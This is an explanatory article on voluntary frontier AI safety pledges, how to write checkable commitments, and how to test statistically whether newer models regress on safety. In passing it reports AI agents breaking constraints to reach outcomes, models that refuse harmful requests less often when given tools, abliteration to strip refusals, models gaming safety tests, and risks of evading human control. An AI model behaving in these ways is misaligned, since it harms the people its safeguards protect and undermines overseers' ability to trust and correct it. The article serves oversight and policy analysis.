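# Monitoring and no-regression commitments in voluntary frontier AI safety pledges

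## What the pledges promise and who checks them

A voluntary frontier AI safety pledge is a public document in which several AI developers make safety commitments that no law requires. The White House collected an early set in 2023, and governments, companies and, most recently, the British king have since added more. Some pledges list concrete tasks and others state values, but few assign anyone to check compliance.

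The pledges mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now, and different pledges define the frontier differently. *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the UK government's announcement of the Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the European Union, defines it by danger, to include the systems that pose the most urgent risks. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* use capability instead. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" of the company making the commitment. Because this compares a company's models only with its own, a company that releases a smaller, cheaper model after its flagship has not promised to test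 the smaller one, however weak its safeguards.

Many developers also have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Each framework covers a single company, unlike a pledge, which several companies make together. A company might write that it will test every new model for the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and hold back any model with that ability until stronger protections are in place.

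Developers give some of their reasons for signing in the pledges themselves. The companies that made the 2023 commitments describe red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as essential to successful products, public confidence and national security. They also intended their promises to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Other motives are easier to infer than to prove. A precaution that slows a company down puts it at less of a disadvantage if its rivals take it too. A company that helps write a voluntary standard may also hope that lawmakers will copy it or decide they don't need to act.

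### The parts of a pledge

A pledge can contain published commitments, milestones agreed with a monitor, and a no-regression commitment. It may have any one of these without the others.

When a company publishes a commitment, outsiders can compare what it promised with what it did, provided they can see what it did and know when to look. The 2023 promise to report on significant new models is public, and anyone can check whether a report exists. But the promise sets no deadline, so outsiders cannot tell when a report is late.

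A milestone is a named deliverable with a due date, agreed with a monitor. The monitor is the body that checks whether developers keep the pledge, and it can be a government office, an auditor, an industry body or a civil-society group. Milestones suit things a company does once, such as setting up a safety team or signing a contract with an outside evaluator. If the deliverable is late, the monitor knows. But a company can set up a team in December and halve it by June without missing a milestone.

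A no-regression commitment is a promise not to fall below a stated level of safety practice or performance after the due date. The drafters fix that level, called the baseline, at a stated time. They may also allow a margin, which is the largest decline that still counts as keeping the promise. The commitment can cover practice, such as always giving outside evaluators at least as many days with a new model as they got this year, or a model's measured behaviour.

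It is easy to confuse this with an absolute threshold or with a promise of continual improvement. Take an invented developer whose current model refuses 96 out of 100 requests for help with a weapon, on a fixed test. The developer could promise any of the following:

- **Absolute threshold:** "We will never deploy a model that refuses fewer than 90."
- **No-regression commitment:** "No later model will refuse fewer than 95." (The baseline is 96 and the margin is one.)
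- **Continual improvement:** "Each new model will refuse more than the one before it."

If the next model refuses 93, the developer has kept the threshold promise but would have broken a promise of either no regression or improvement. If the next model refuses 96 again, the developer would have broken only the promise of improvement.

Setting a threshold requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, which developers and governments have found hard to agree on. A no-regression commitment is easier to negotiate because it uses current practice as the baseline. However, a developer with poor safeguards then promises only not to make them worse, while the most careful developer takes on the strictest obligation. A threshold, by contrast, allows any decline that stops short of it. A commitment to continual improvement can be met with trivial gains, although it sounds the most ambitious of the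 three, and a developer that already has a perfect score cannot meet it. A drafter worried about both poor starting points and slow decline will probably want a threshold and a no-regression commitment together.

### The pledges from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 White House text has eight commitments. Companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised tools for identifying AI-generated sound and images, public reports on new models, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer detection. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France.

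Three more pledges came in the autumn of 2026. Leading US developers and the Trump administration agreed to the White House Accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on 29 September. The Paris Call followed on 9 November and the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. By then the accord had its first due dates, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

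In the table, a floor is any level of safety that developers promise not to fall below, whether they define it by a threshold or a baseline.

| Pledge | Deliverable | Date | Monitor | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes: for example, a public report on each significant new model in scope | No | No | No stated level, though some minimum practices, such as restricted access to unreleased weights |
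| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes: a published safety framework | Yes: the next summit, in France (February 2025) | No | In part: risk thresholds, which each company sets for itself |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Yes: safety teams, evaluation partnerships, internal controls and compliance review committees (LaCasse) | Yes, added in December: 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Yes: the White House AI task force | None in the four milestones |
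| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Yes: for example, a public repository of evaluation material | No | In part: national authorities, for the safety standards they set or recognise | In part: those same standards, with no level in the call itself |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced; absolute limits await an international agreement |

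On present evidence, none of the five has all three parts. The White House Accord comes closest, with deliverables, dates and a monitor, but its four milestones are all things to set up. A company could meet every one on time and then let its standards slip. The Seoul thresholds and the Paris standards are minimums of a kind, but they don't depend on what a company has already achieved, so they aren't no-regression commitments.

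### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, some in Paris and others by video. Their declaration has two official titles, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Governments and companies both signed it and made several of its promises jointly, which makes it harder to tell who has failed if nothing happens.

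The signatories first commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. They single out misuse, especially in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also single out the risks of growing autonomy and of models that behave in ways their developers did not intend, up to a loss of human control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. They also see a role for the existing International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in making results comparable across countries.

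A second group of promises concerns responsibility. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". This goes further than the 2023 White House text, whose promises to test and report apply to public releases.

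The developers' remaining promises are looser. They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company that now gives outsiders little access could argue that it already keeps this promise. Developers acknowledge the risk that people will strip safeguards from models, including by abliteration (altering a model's internal workings to remove its trained refusals), but they promise no particular step against it. They recognise the importance of continuous risk management and of reporting lines that protect internal researchers. They are also "committed to working on" a governance structure with defined responsibilities and independent oversight, but they do not promise to have one.

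The last group covers warnings and incidents. Signatories want rapid alerts and a common way to classify incidents, but they agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments take on a firmer duty here than companies do, committing to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. They also recognise that the law needs to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

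The French AI safety group CeSIA responded that the call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, published the day after the signing. Stanciuc also notes the absence of shared risk limits. The wording largely supports the criticism. The call sets no due dates and no risk level at which a developer must stop, and it has no consequences for signatories that do nothing. Macron had described the outcome more favourably, writing that everyone present had made commitments on independent evaluation, on alerts after serious incidents and on the responsibility of developers. The clause on national standards gives his account some support, because the promise of strict compliance gains substance where a government sets a demanding standard and inspects against it, though it means little where a government sets none.

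Missing signatories are a further limit. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

Sources differ on who signed. The list that the Dutch government published beneath the text has nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia) and nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom). Stanciuc counts ten companies, adding Sakana AI, and six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The government list is better evidence than a press count because it comes from a signatory and is attached to the text, so nine is the better figure for companies. Sakana AI may have supported the call without signing it, as some research groups did, but that is a guess.

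### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could champion a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together leaders from the United States and Europe, then ran confidential discussions and published the resulting principles on 4 December, the day of a reception at Buckingham Palace. According to the launch announcement, which IT-Online (2026) carried, the principles are meant to express human values and limits against which people can judge their choices as AI develops, not to prescribe a regulatory system.

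Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) covers all ten principles and calls them voluntary. The first two are that AI is an essential engine of human progress and that prudence at the frontier is common sense. Others are that AI must serve people and the environment, that power brings responsibility and must not go unchecked, and that humans must remain responsible where the stakes are highest. The principles apply in the physical world as much as in the digital one. They also call for AI to be safe, honest and transparent by design, and for people to share its benefits and burdens fairly. The last two are that AI can and should widen access to decent work, and bring the benefits of education to the young and the disadvantaged.

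Compliance with any of these would be hard to monitor, because none describes an act that a company either has or has not performed by a given day. The closest the principles come to a threshold is a passage that Infobae takes from the Guardian. It refers to future absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication (AI systems that copy themselves without human control) and attacks on critical systems, which an international agreement would set. Governments may attempt such an agreement. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted G20 leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester in November 2027, the Associated Press reported.

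Several people who welcomed the principles treated them as a beginning. The King hopes they will encourage people to "translate principle into practice", according to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said this would involve clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring as the system changes, and the means to intervene when something goes wrong. Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show why companies cannot keep deciding alone what happens.

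Press accounts also differ on whether any company signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, and adds that it is unclear how far the principles bind anyone. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says the guidelines were "developed with" Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. The Associated Press reports that representatives of the same four companies were "on hand" at publication, and mentions no signature. The launch announcement, which is the closest of these to the source, describes a meeting and further discussions and quotes an OpenAI executive in support, but does not list any signatories. On that evidence, the companies took part in drafting the principles, but it would be wrong to say they signed them unless Ditchley or the companies produce a signed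 list. A monitor would need such a list before holding any of these companies to the principles, since a company that only joined the discussions can fairly say it never made the promise.

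## Writing a commitment that can be checked

Outsiders can judge whether a company has kept a commitment only if two people would read its wording the same way. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted to score 16 companies on the eight White House commitments of 2023, but the text had no "decidable criteria" for saying that a company had done enough. They therefore split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company and at first disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 answers, partly because the commitments were ambiguous.

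### What a checkable commitment needs

A checkable commitment specifies who must do what, for which models, at what stage of a model's life, and by when. It also specifies what evidence will show that this was done and who receives that evidence. If any of these details is missing, a signatory can argue that it has kept the commitment, or at least has not broken it yet.

A commitment should assign the act to a single company or, better, a named role inside it, because parties to a joint promise can each wait for the others. Its verb should leave no doubt about whether the act happened. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced in December 2026 that companies in its accord "will aim to have" a board committee meet by 31 January 2027, but "committed to having in place" minimum internal standards by the same date. If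 a company's committee has not met by the deadline, the company can still say that it aimed to meet it. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, similarly recommends that companies distinguish their plans from binding commitments.

Scope matters because a company can satisfy a promise that has nothing to do with its business. Wang and colleagues gave 14 of the 16 companies full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of those 14 make no models that produce either. The stage of testing matters because a company may change a model before releasing it. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien point out that the 2023 text doesn't specify whether outside experts will test the version a company is about to release or an earlier one.

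A commitment needs a deadline, so that others can tell when it is late, and a named recipient, who will notice if nothing arrives. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access (cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*). Wang and colleagues recommend that drafters also specify what evidence would be enough to show completion. They suggest, for example, that each company publish a report six months after signing on what it did about each commitment.

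The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains commitments with nearly all of these elements. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a provider whose model leads to a serious cybersecurity breach to send an initial report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of the model's involvement, barring exceptional circumstances. The report must include the dates, the harm and the chain of events, among other things. The Code differs from a pledge because companies sign it to comply with a law, the AI Act. The European Commission also notes that the safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Drafters of a purely voluntary pledge can still copy the form of these commitments.

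### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments with 16 companies in May 2024, and the UK government had added more signatories to its list by February 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The promise to publish a safety framework is the only one with a deadline, and it is easier to check from outside than the eight numbered commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of twenty signatories had not published one.

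| | What signatories promise | What they decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives, including before deployment | Whether to assess before and during training, and whether to consider outside evaluations (both "as appropriate") |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, and check whether models have breached them | Where the thresholds lie, and how far home governments help set them ("as appropriate") |
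| III | To explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | To set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy it if they cannot keep the risks below | How much risk remains after safeguards |
| V | To keep investing in their ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | To adhere to I–V and assign roles and resources | What counts as "sufficient resources" |
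| VII | To be publicly transparent about I–VI, and share more detail with trusted actors | What to withhold as risky or commercially sensitive, and what to share privately ("as appropriate") |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders help assess their risks, their frameworks and their adherence | Whether to involve outsiders ("if at all") |

The phrase "as appropriate" weakens commitment I more than any other wording in it. A company that does no assessment until training is over can say that earlier assessment was not appropriate, and the text names nobody who could overrule it.

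Drafters do have legitimate reasons to use such words. A half-trained model may be too weak for a test of weapons knowledge to reveal anything, and a company making a small change to an old model may have little new to assess. Not every home government has experts who could help set a threshold for biological risk. The introduction to the commitments also says that the science is still evolving, and it allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why.

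The exception in Seoul commitment VII covers information that would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Some exception is unavoidable, since a full account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. Commercial sensitivity alone is not enough to justify withholding information, but the company judges what is disproportionate, and outsiders cannot review its decision without seeing what it withheld. The EU Code also lets providers remove sensitive material from what they publish, but they must give the AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks within five business days of approving them. Under the Seoul exception, it is possible that nobody outside the company sees the withheld material.

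Commitment IV is the strongest of the eight. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the commitment's last sentence as a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. That is a fair reading of the words, but the company sets the threshold, estimates the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can at least check whether the threshold is testable. Under a note to the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so a company that publishes one too vague to test has fallen short of the pledge's standard, whatever its models can do.

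### Interpreting "before and during training"

Read together, commitments I and VII leave companies with a practical problem. If a company should assess risks before training and be transparent about how it does so, it has to work out what to disclose before training starts, and to whom. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes eight items:

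- the expected start and end dates of training
- the computing power the company expects to use
- a description of the training data, such as how far it includes biological sequences
- the capabilities the company expects, and whether they will approach a risk threshold
- how it will monitor the model during training
- the location, ownership, energy source and total power of the computing cluster
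- its physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures
- who will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how long

The Seoul text lists none of these as things to disclose before training. A company could read the same two commitments and conclude that it only has to publish one sentence about its assessment policy.

Outsiders can use several of the items to check the others. From the length of training, the computing power and the amount of data, they can roughly forecast how capable a model will be using scaling laws (regular relationships between what goes into training and how well the model performs). If a company predicts a modest model but plans an enormous training run, a government has reason to ask questions. A monitor can also compare the promised evaluators and testing time with what the company reports at release.

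Deciding who should receive each item is harder. Belfield suggests that a company could publicly state that its security is sufficient and give the details only to trusted actors such as its home government. Companies have little reason to hide who their evaluators are, since they usually name them after training. But disclosing dates and computing power could reveal costs and release plans to rivals, and describing the training data could supply evidence for copyright lawsuits. Belfield thinks competition law should not be an obstacle if companies disclose to the public or to governments and not privately to selected competitors.

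For dates, computing power and data, however, Belfield concludes only that the costs and benefits "must be weighed against one another". Two companies could follow this advice carefully and still disclose different things. A drafter who wants comparable disclosures will have to weigh these costs and benefits in advance and write the result into the commitment.

### Promises to publish, to follow a procedure and to achieve a result

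A promise to publish something is the easiest kind to check, because anyone can look for the document and see when it appeared. But a company can keep that promise by publishing a document with no substance. Under commitment VIII, for example, a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. That admission has some value because critics can quote it, but a drafter who wants more has to list what the document must contain.

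To check that a company followed a procedure, a monitor needs internal evidence, such as test logs, contracts with evaluators, minutes of the meeting that approved a release, and interviews with staff. The company has to cooperate, and the monitor needs people who can tell a serious test from a token one. Even then, a company can follow the procedure without acting on the results. It could red-team a model thoroughly, find serious flaws and still release it on schedule. As Ee and O'Brien observe, the 2023 commitments do not explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release.

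Wang and colleagues found milder cases of the same problem. All 16 companies belonged to a US government consortium, which counted as a forum for sharing information, but only seven got credit for joining a forum that shares information on risks. Salesforce claimed credit for its programme rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

A promised result is closest to what the public cares about and takes the most work to check. Suppose a company promises that its model will refuse requests for help with a biological weapon. The monitor needs access to the model, a set of test requests, people who know enough biology to judge the answers, and a rule for how many failures are too many, and it must repeat the test for each new version. The company could pass the test by training the model on similar requests, and the model might then refuse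 those but answer the same question in different words. Companies also have a reason not to promise results, because results depend partly on events outside their control, such as someone finding a new way around the safeguards.

Most of the Seoul commitments concern procedures or publications. Commitment IV comes closest to promising a result, namely that risks will stay below a threshold, but it relies on the company's own assessment of those risks.

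### Rewriting commitment I

The part of commitment I about assessing risks "as appropriate, before and during training" shows what filling in the elements involves. A drafter could rewrite it for an invented Company A as follows, with numbers that are only placeholders:

> The chief safety officer of Company A will ensure that the company assesses how far each model in scope could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. A model is in scope if the company plans to train it with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not the company plans to release it. At least 14 days before training begins, the company will send the monitor a written forecast of the model's capabilities. It will run the tests in Annex A when training has used 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the planned computing power, and will send the monitor a report within ten business days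 of each round. Each report will give the date, the model version, the full results and the name of the person who decided what to do next. Within 30 days of the end of training, the company will publish the date of every assessment and a summary of the results. It will tell the monitor what it left out of the summary and why.

The four rounds of testing follow the EU Code, under which providers run lighter tests at trigger points they define, for example by time, computing power or stage of development.

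The main benefit of a checkable commitment is that the monitor can find some breaches without judging anyone's motives. If a report gives 1 March as the test date and arrives on 1 April, the company is late, regardless of any argument about what was appropriate. Staff also know what they have to do, and outsiders can compare companies that sign the same text. The company can still keep commercial secrets out of its public summary, but the monitor will know it has done so.

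The rewrite also covers only three kinds of risk, while the original covers them all, so a company could comply without ever testing whether a model evades human control. The fixed computing-power threshold will become outdated. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU safety chapter warned that the AI Act's own threshold, 10²⁵ operations, covered a handful of models when the law passed but could cover hundreds within a few years. A fixed threshold also misses dangerous models trained with less computing power. The company must produce a forecast and four reports for every model in scope, even unremarkable ones, and some companies that signed the original would probably refuse to sign this version.

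Both versions have other weaknesses. If a company never mentions a training run, the monitor may not know that a forecast is missing. If the tests in Annex A are poor, the reports would be useless even if they arrived on time. And because the company promises only to follow a procedure, it could find alarming results at 50 per cent, report them on time and carry on. To prevent that, the drafter would have to tie the results to a rule for stopping, which commitment IV covers.

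### The argument over precise and loose wording

Governments that regulate frontier AI face a similar choice between specific rules and high-level principles. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) analyses this choice. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and can encourage box-ticking. High-level principles are harder to enforce, but they adapt better and suit cases where nobody is sure which behaviour would best reduce the risk. Because many safety practices are still new and developers are best placed to improve them, the paper recommends starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules over time.

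Loose wording also gets more organizations to sign. The first Seoul signatories included the leading American companies, the phone maker Samsung, a research institute in Abu Dhabi and a Chinese developer. A text that suits them all has to be general, and if only the most careful companies signed a strict text, the others would have made no promise at all. Company lawyers also have a reason to prefer general wording, because a more exact published promise makes it easier to show, perhaps in court, that the company broke it.

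Wang and colleagues, however, question whether such general commitments mean anything. The 2023 text includes a promise to protect children, and they gave Meta credit for it because the company works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. With wording that broad, a company can earn credit for one good act whatever else it does. Because signatories vary, they propose writing different commitments for different companies, or for companies with different roles in the industry. The White House did this in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, where Meta and Microsoft took on different obligations.

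The case for principles also depends on outside monitoring, which most pledges lack. Schuett and colleagues want regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers comply, so that someone other than the developer judges whether a step was good enough. Without a monitor, each signatory interprets its own promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the 2023 and Seoul commitments, among others, and finds no forum before which AI companies must justify their safety decisions. Under the White House Accord, each company commits to working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies' auditors could therefore apply different standards.

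The EU Code shows how loose wording can work under supervision. It uses "appropriate" throughout, but defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and providers must be ready to justify their choice of methods to the AI Office. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also has sharper reporting commitments instead of key performance indicators.

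A voluntary pledge can specify the responsible person, the deadline and the recipient of the evidence in its main text, since these need not change quickly. Testing methods do change quickly, so the tests can go in an annex that the monitor updates. Wang and colleagues also suggest moving fine detail into appendices, to keep the main text readable.

A precise promise can be easier to accept if it is conditional. AI Lab Watch suggests that companies commit to some safety measures only if particular warning signs appear, so that they don't have to guard against a danger that may never arise. If a measure would be burdensome and ineffective for one company acting alone, the company could promise to act once it has assurance that all other frontier developers will do the same. The drafter then has to define the condition as exactly as the act, and say who decides whether it has been met. If the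 company decides this alone, it has as much discretion as it had under "as appropriate".

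## Setting the baseline and testing for regression

A no-regression commitment has the same requirements as any other checkable commitment, but its drafter also has to decide what must not decline, when to set the baseline, how wide a margin to allow, and which test to use. A promise that "no later model will be less safe than this one" specifies none of this.

Newer models are not reliably safer than older ones. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, which test whether AI agents break constraints to achieve an outcome. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. The clearest rises were in Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9 points). With so few scenarios, the smaller changes are less certain. According to *Non-Monotonic Safety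 Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), the safety of Google's Gemma models declined with Gemma 3, but Gemma 4 resisted attacks better than any earlier generation.

### What must not decline

A drafter can hold constant the written policy, the safeguards in use, a measured rate, or the risk that remains after safeguards are applied.

| What stays constant | Example of a promise | How safety could still decline |
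|---|---|---|
| Written policy | "We will not remove any requirement from our safety framework." | Staff stop following the framework |
| Safeguards in use | "Every later model will run behind the same filters." | The filters work less well on the new model |
| Measured rate | "The filters will catch at least as large a share of harmful requests in our tests." | More people misuse the model, or each miss does more harm |
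| Remaining risk | "No later model will add more to the risk of a biological attack." | The developer underestimates the risk |

The written policy is the easiest baseline for outsiders to check. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' safety frameworks clause by clause and finds that some commitments have weakened or disappeared. But an unchanged document is little evidence of what staff do or how well the safeguards work.

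A promise to keep the same safeguards has a different weakness, because a safeguard can become less effective when something around it changes. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested seven models on three sets of harmful requests, with and without access to tools. All seven refused less often on all three sets when they had tools. On one set, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 requests without tools that it did not refuse with them, while the reverse was true of 96 requests. The models were the same in both conditions, so a developer that gave an existing model new tools could truthfully say its safety training had not changed.

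A measured rate picks up this kind of decline if it measures the right thing. Refusals are easy to count, but fewer refusals can mean either that a model has become less safe or that it has stopped turning down harmless requests. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often by default than earlier versions. In an experiment in *Enmo Safety* (2026), revising the instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 cut refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7% while unsafe behaviour stayed at 1.1%. A promise never to refuse less would have prohibited that improvement. It is better to commit to not increasing the rate of unsafe behaviour, and to report needless refusals separately. A rate can also describe how well people can oversee a model, including its monitorability, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025)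 discusses.

The remaining risk matters most and is the hardest to measure. For misuse, a rough estimate of the expected harm is

number of harmful requests × share that the safeguards miss × average harm per miss.

If filters miss 5% of 10,000 harmful requests a month, 500 get through. If use of the model doubles, and misuse doubles with it, 1,000 get through at the same miss rate. The developer would have to halve the miss rate to 2.5% to keep the number at 500. A more capable model also raises the average harm per miss, because its answers are more likely to work.

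Developers already produce some of the evidence needed for a promise about remaining risk. Safety frameworks commonly require them to evaluate a model's capabilities first and then analyse the risk left after mitigation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But these analyses depend heavily on judgement, and a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

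Drafters could borrow a definition from the EU Code, which lets a provider treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model only under several conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, although the provider can disregard small capability gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. Under this definition, a much more capable model does not count as similarly safe just because it has the same filters. A pledge could combine a measured rate with this idea by requiring the developer to redo its risk analysis whenever capability or use rises by a stated amount.

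### Choosing the date and the margin

If the baseline date comes after the announcement of a pledge, a developer can weaken its safeguards before that date and then promise not to go below the weaker level. An earlier date avoids this, but only if the developer still has the model from that time or good records of how it performed.

Keeping the old model is the safer option, because tests change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on both a persistent set of cases and a fresh one, in case the developer has trained the model on the persistent set. The monitor can't compare the new model's score on fresh cases with the old model's score on different ones, so the developer has to run both models on the fresh cases, each with the safeguards it had in use.

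The same judges should also assess both models. In the Gemma study, two judges agreed on whether a model had refused 96.2% of the time, but they agreed on whether an answer was harmful little more often than chance would produce (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A developer that changed judges between releases could create an apparent decline or hide a real one.

With a margin of zero, even a trivial difference counts as a failure. The automated check in *Enmo Safety* rejected any revision that raised the rate of unsafe behaviour. After a platform error lost one result, the check compared 1 unsafe case in 89 with 1 in 90, counted the difference as a rise and rejected a harmless revision. The researchers then changed the check to compare only cases that had a result under both versions.

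Non-inferiority trials in medicine aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a margin that researchers set beforehand. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* describes two principles for choosing this margin in guidance from American and European regulators. The new treatment should preserve part of the standard treatment's benefit over no treatment, typically at least half. The loss should also be no larger than doctors would find clinically acceptable. If the principles give different margins, researchers should use the narrower one.

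For an AI safeguard, the equivalent of no treatment is the same model with the safeguard switched off. If a model refuses 60% of harmful requests on its own, and filters raise the share stopped to 95%, the filters contribute 35 percentage points. Preserving half of that contribution would allow a loss of 17.5 points. That loss would be unacceptable for biological weapons risks, so the drafter has to decide directly how many more harmful requests may get through.

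Expressing the margin in misses helps show how much decline it allows. From a starting point of 95%, a margin of 3 points allows misses to rise from 5 to 8 per 100, an increase of 60%. From 99%, it allows them to quadruple. A drafter could instead promise that misses will not rise by more than a fifth, which from 95% is a margin of 1 point. This stricter promise takes more testing to check. Even if both models catch exactly 95%, the developer needs about 3,650 separate test cases for each model to rule out a decline of 1 point, compared with about 400 for a decline of 3 points.

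### Testing for a decline

Take a safeguard that catches 95% of 1,000 test cases on the old model and 93% of 1,000 on the new one, under a pledge with a margin of 3 points. The measured change is −2 points, which appears to be within the margin. But another 1,000 cases would have given a slightly different result, so the monitor needs to know which true changes are consistent with the data. For two separate samples, the usual 95% interval is the measured change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here the standard error is

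√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0106, or 1.06 points,

so the interval runs from about −4.1 to +0.1 points.

Whether the developer has kept its promise depends on the test in the pledge. If it promised "no significant decline", it passes as long as the interval includes zero. If it promised to pass a non-inferiority test, the whole interval must lie above −3. The table shows both verdicts, and what they would be if the developer got the same percentages from 5,000 cases per model.

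| Cases per model | 95% interval for the change | "No significant decline" | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −4.1 to +0.1 points | Passes | Fails |
| 5,000 | −2.9 to −1.1 points | Fails | Passes |

Both verdicts reverse, even though the safeguard performs identically in the two rows. With 5,000 cases, it is clear that performance has declined, but by less than 3 points.

Under a test for "no significant decline", a lack of evidence favours the developer, so a developer can improve its chances of passing by testing less. With only 200 cases per model, a new model that is truly 3 points worse would pass about three times in four. A non-inferiority test requires the developer to show that a large decline is unlikely, which gives it a reason to test more. This need not be an unreasonable burden, since a developer whose models both truly catch 95% has almost a nine in ten chance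 of passing with 1,000 cases per model.

A pledge should therefore use a non-inferiority test, but failing one does not prove that safety has declined beyond the margin. The interval from 1,000 cases includes both no change and a decline of 4 points, so the result is inconclusive. The pledge could require the developer to test more cases before release, and count releasing the model without passing as a breach.

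A decline can pass the test and still be harmful. In this example, misses rose from 5 to 7 per 100, so 40% more harmful requests would succeed if the model received the same requests as before. A monitor should publish the change in misses alongside the pass or fail result.

A developer can often get a narrower interval from the same number of cases by running both models on the same ones. Suppose the safeguard still catches 95% of cases on the old model and 93% on the new one, but both models now run on the same 1,000 cases, of which 40 are caught only on the old model and 20 only on the new one. The interval for the change is then about −3.5 to −0.5 percentage points, and the developer fails both tests. The study of models with tools used a paired method, McNemar's test, which considers only the cases where the two outcomes differ.

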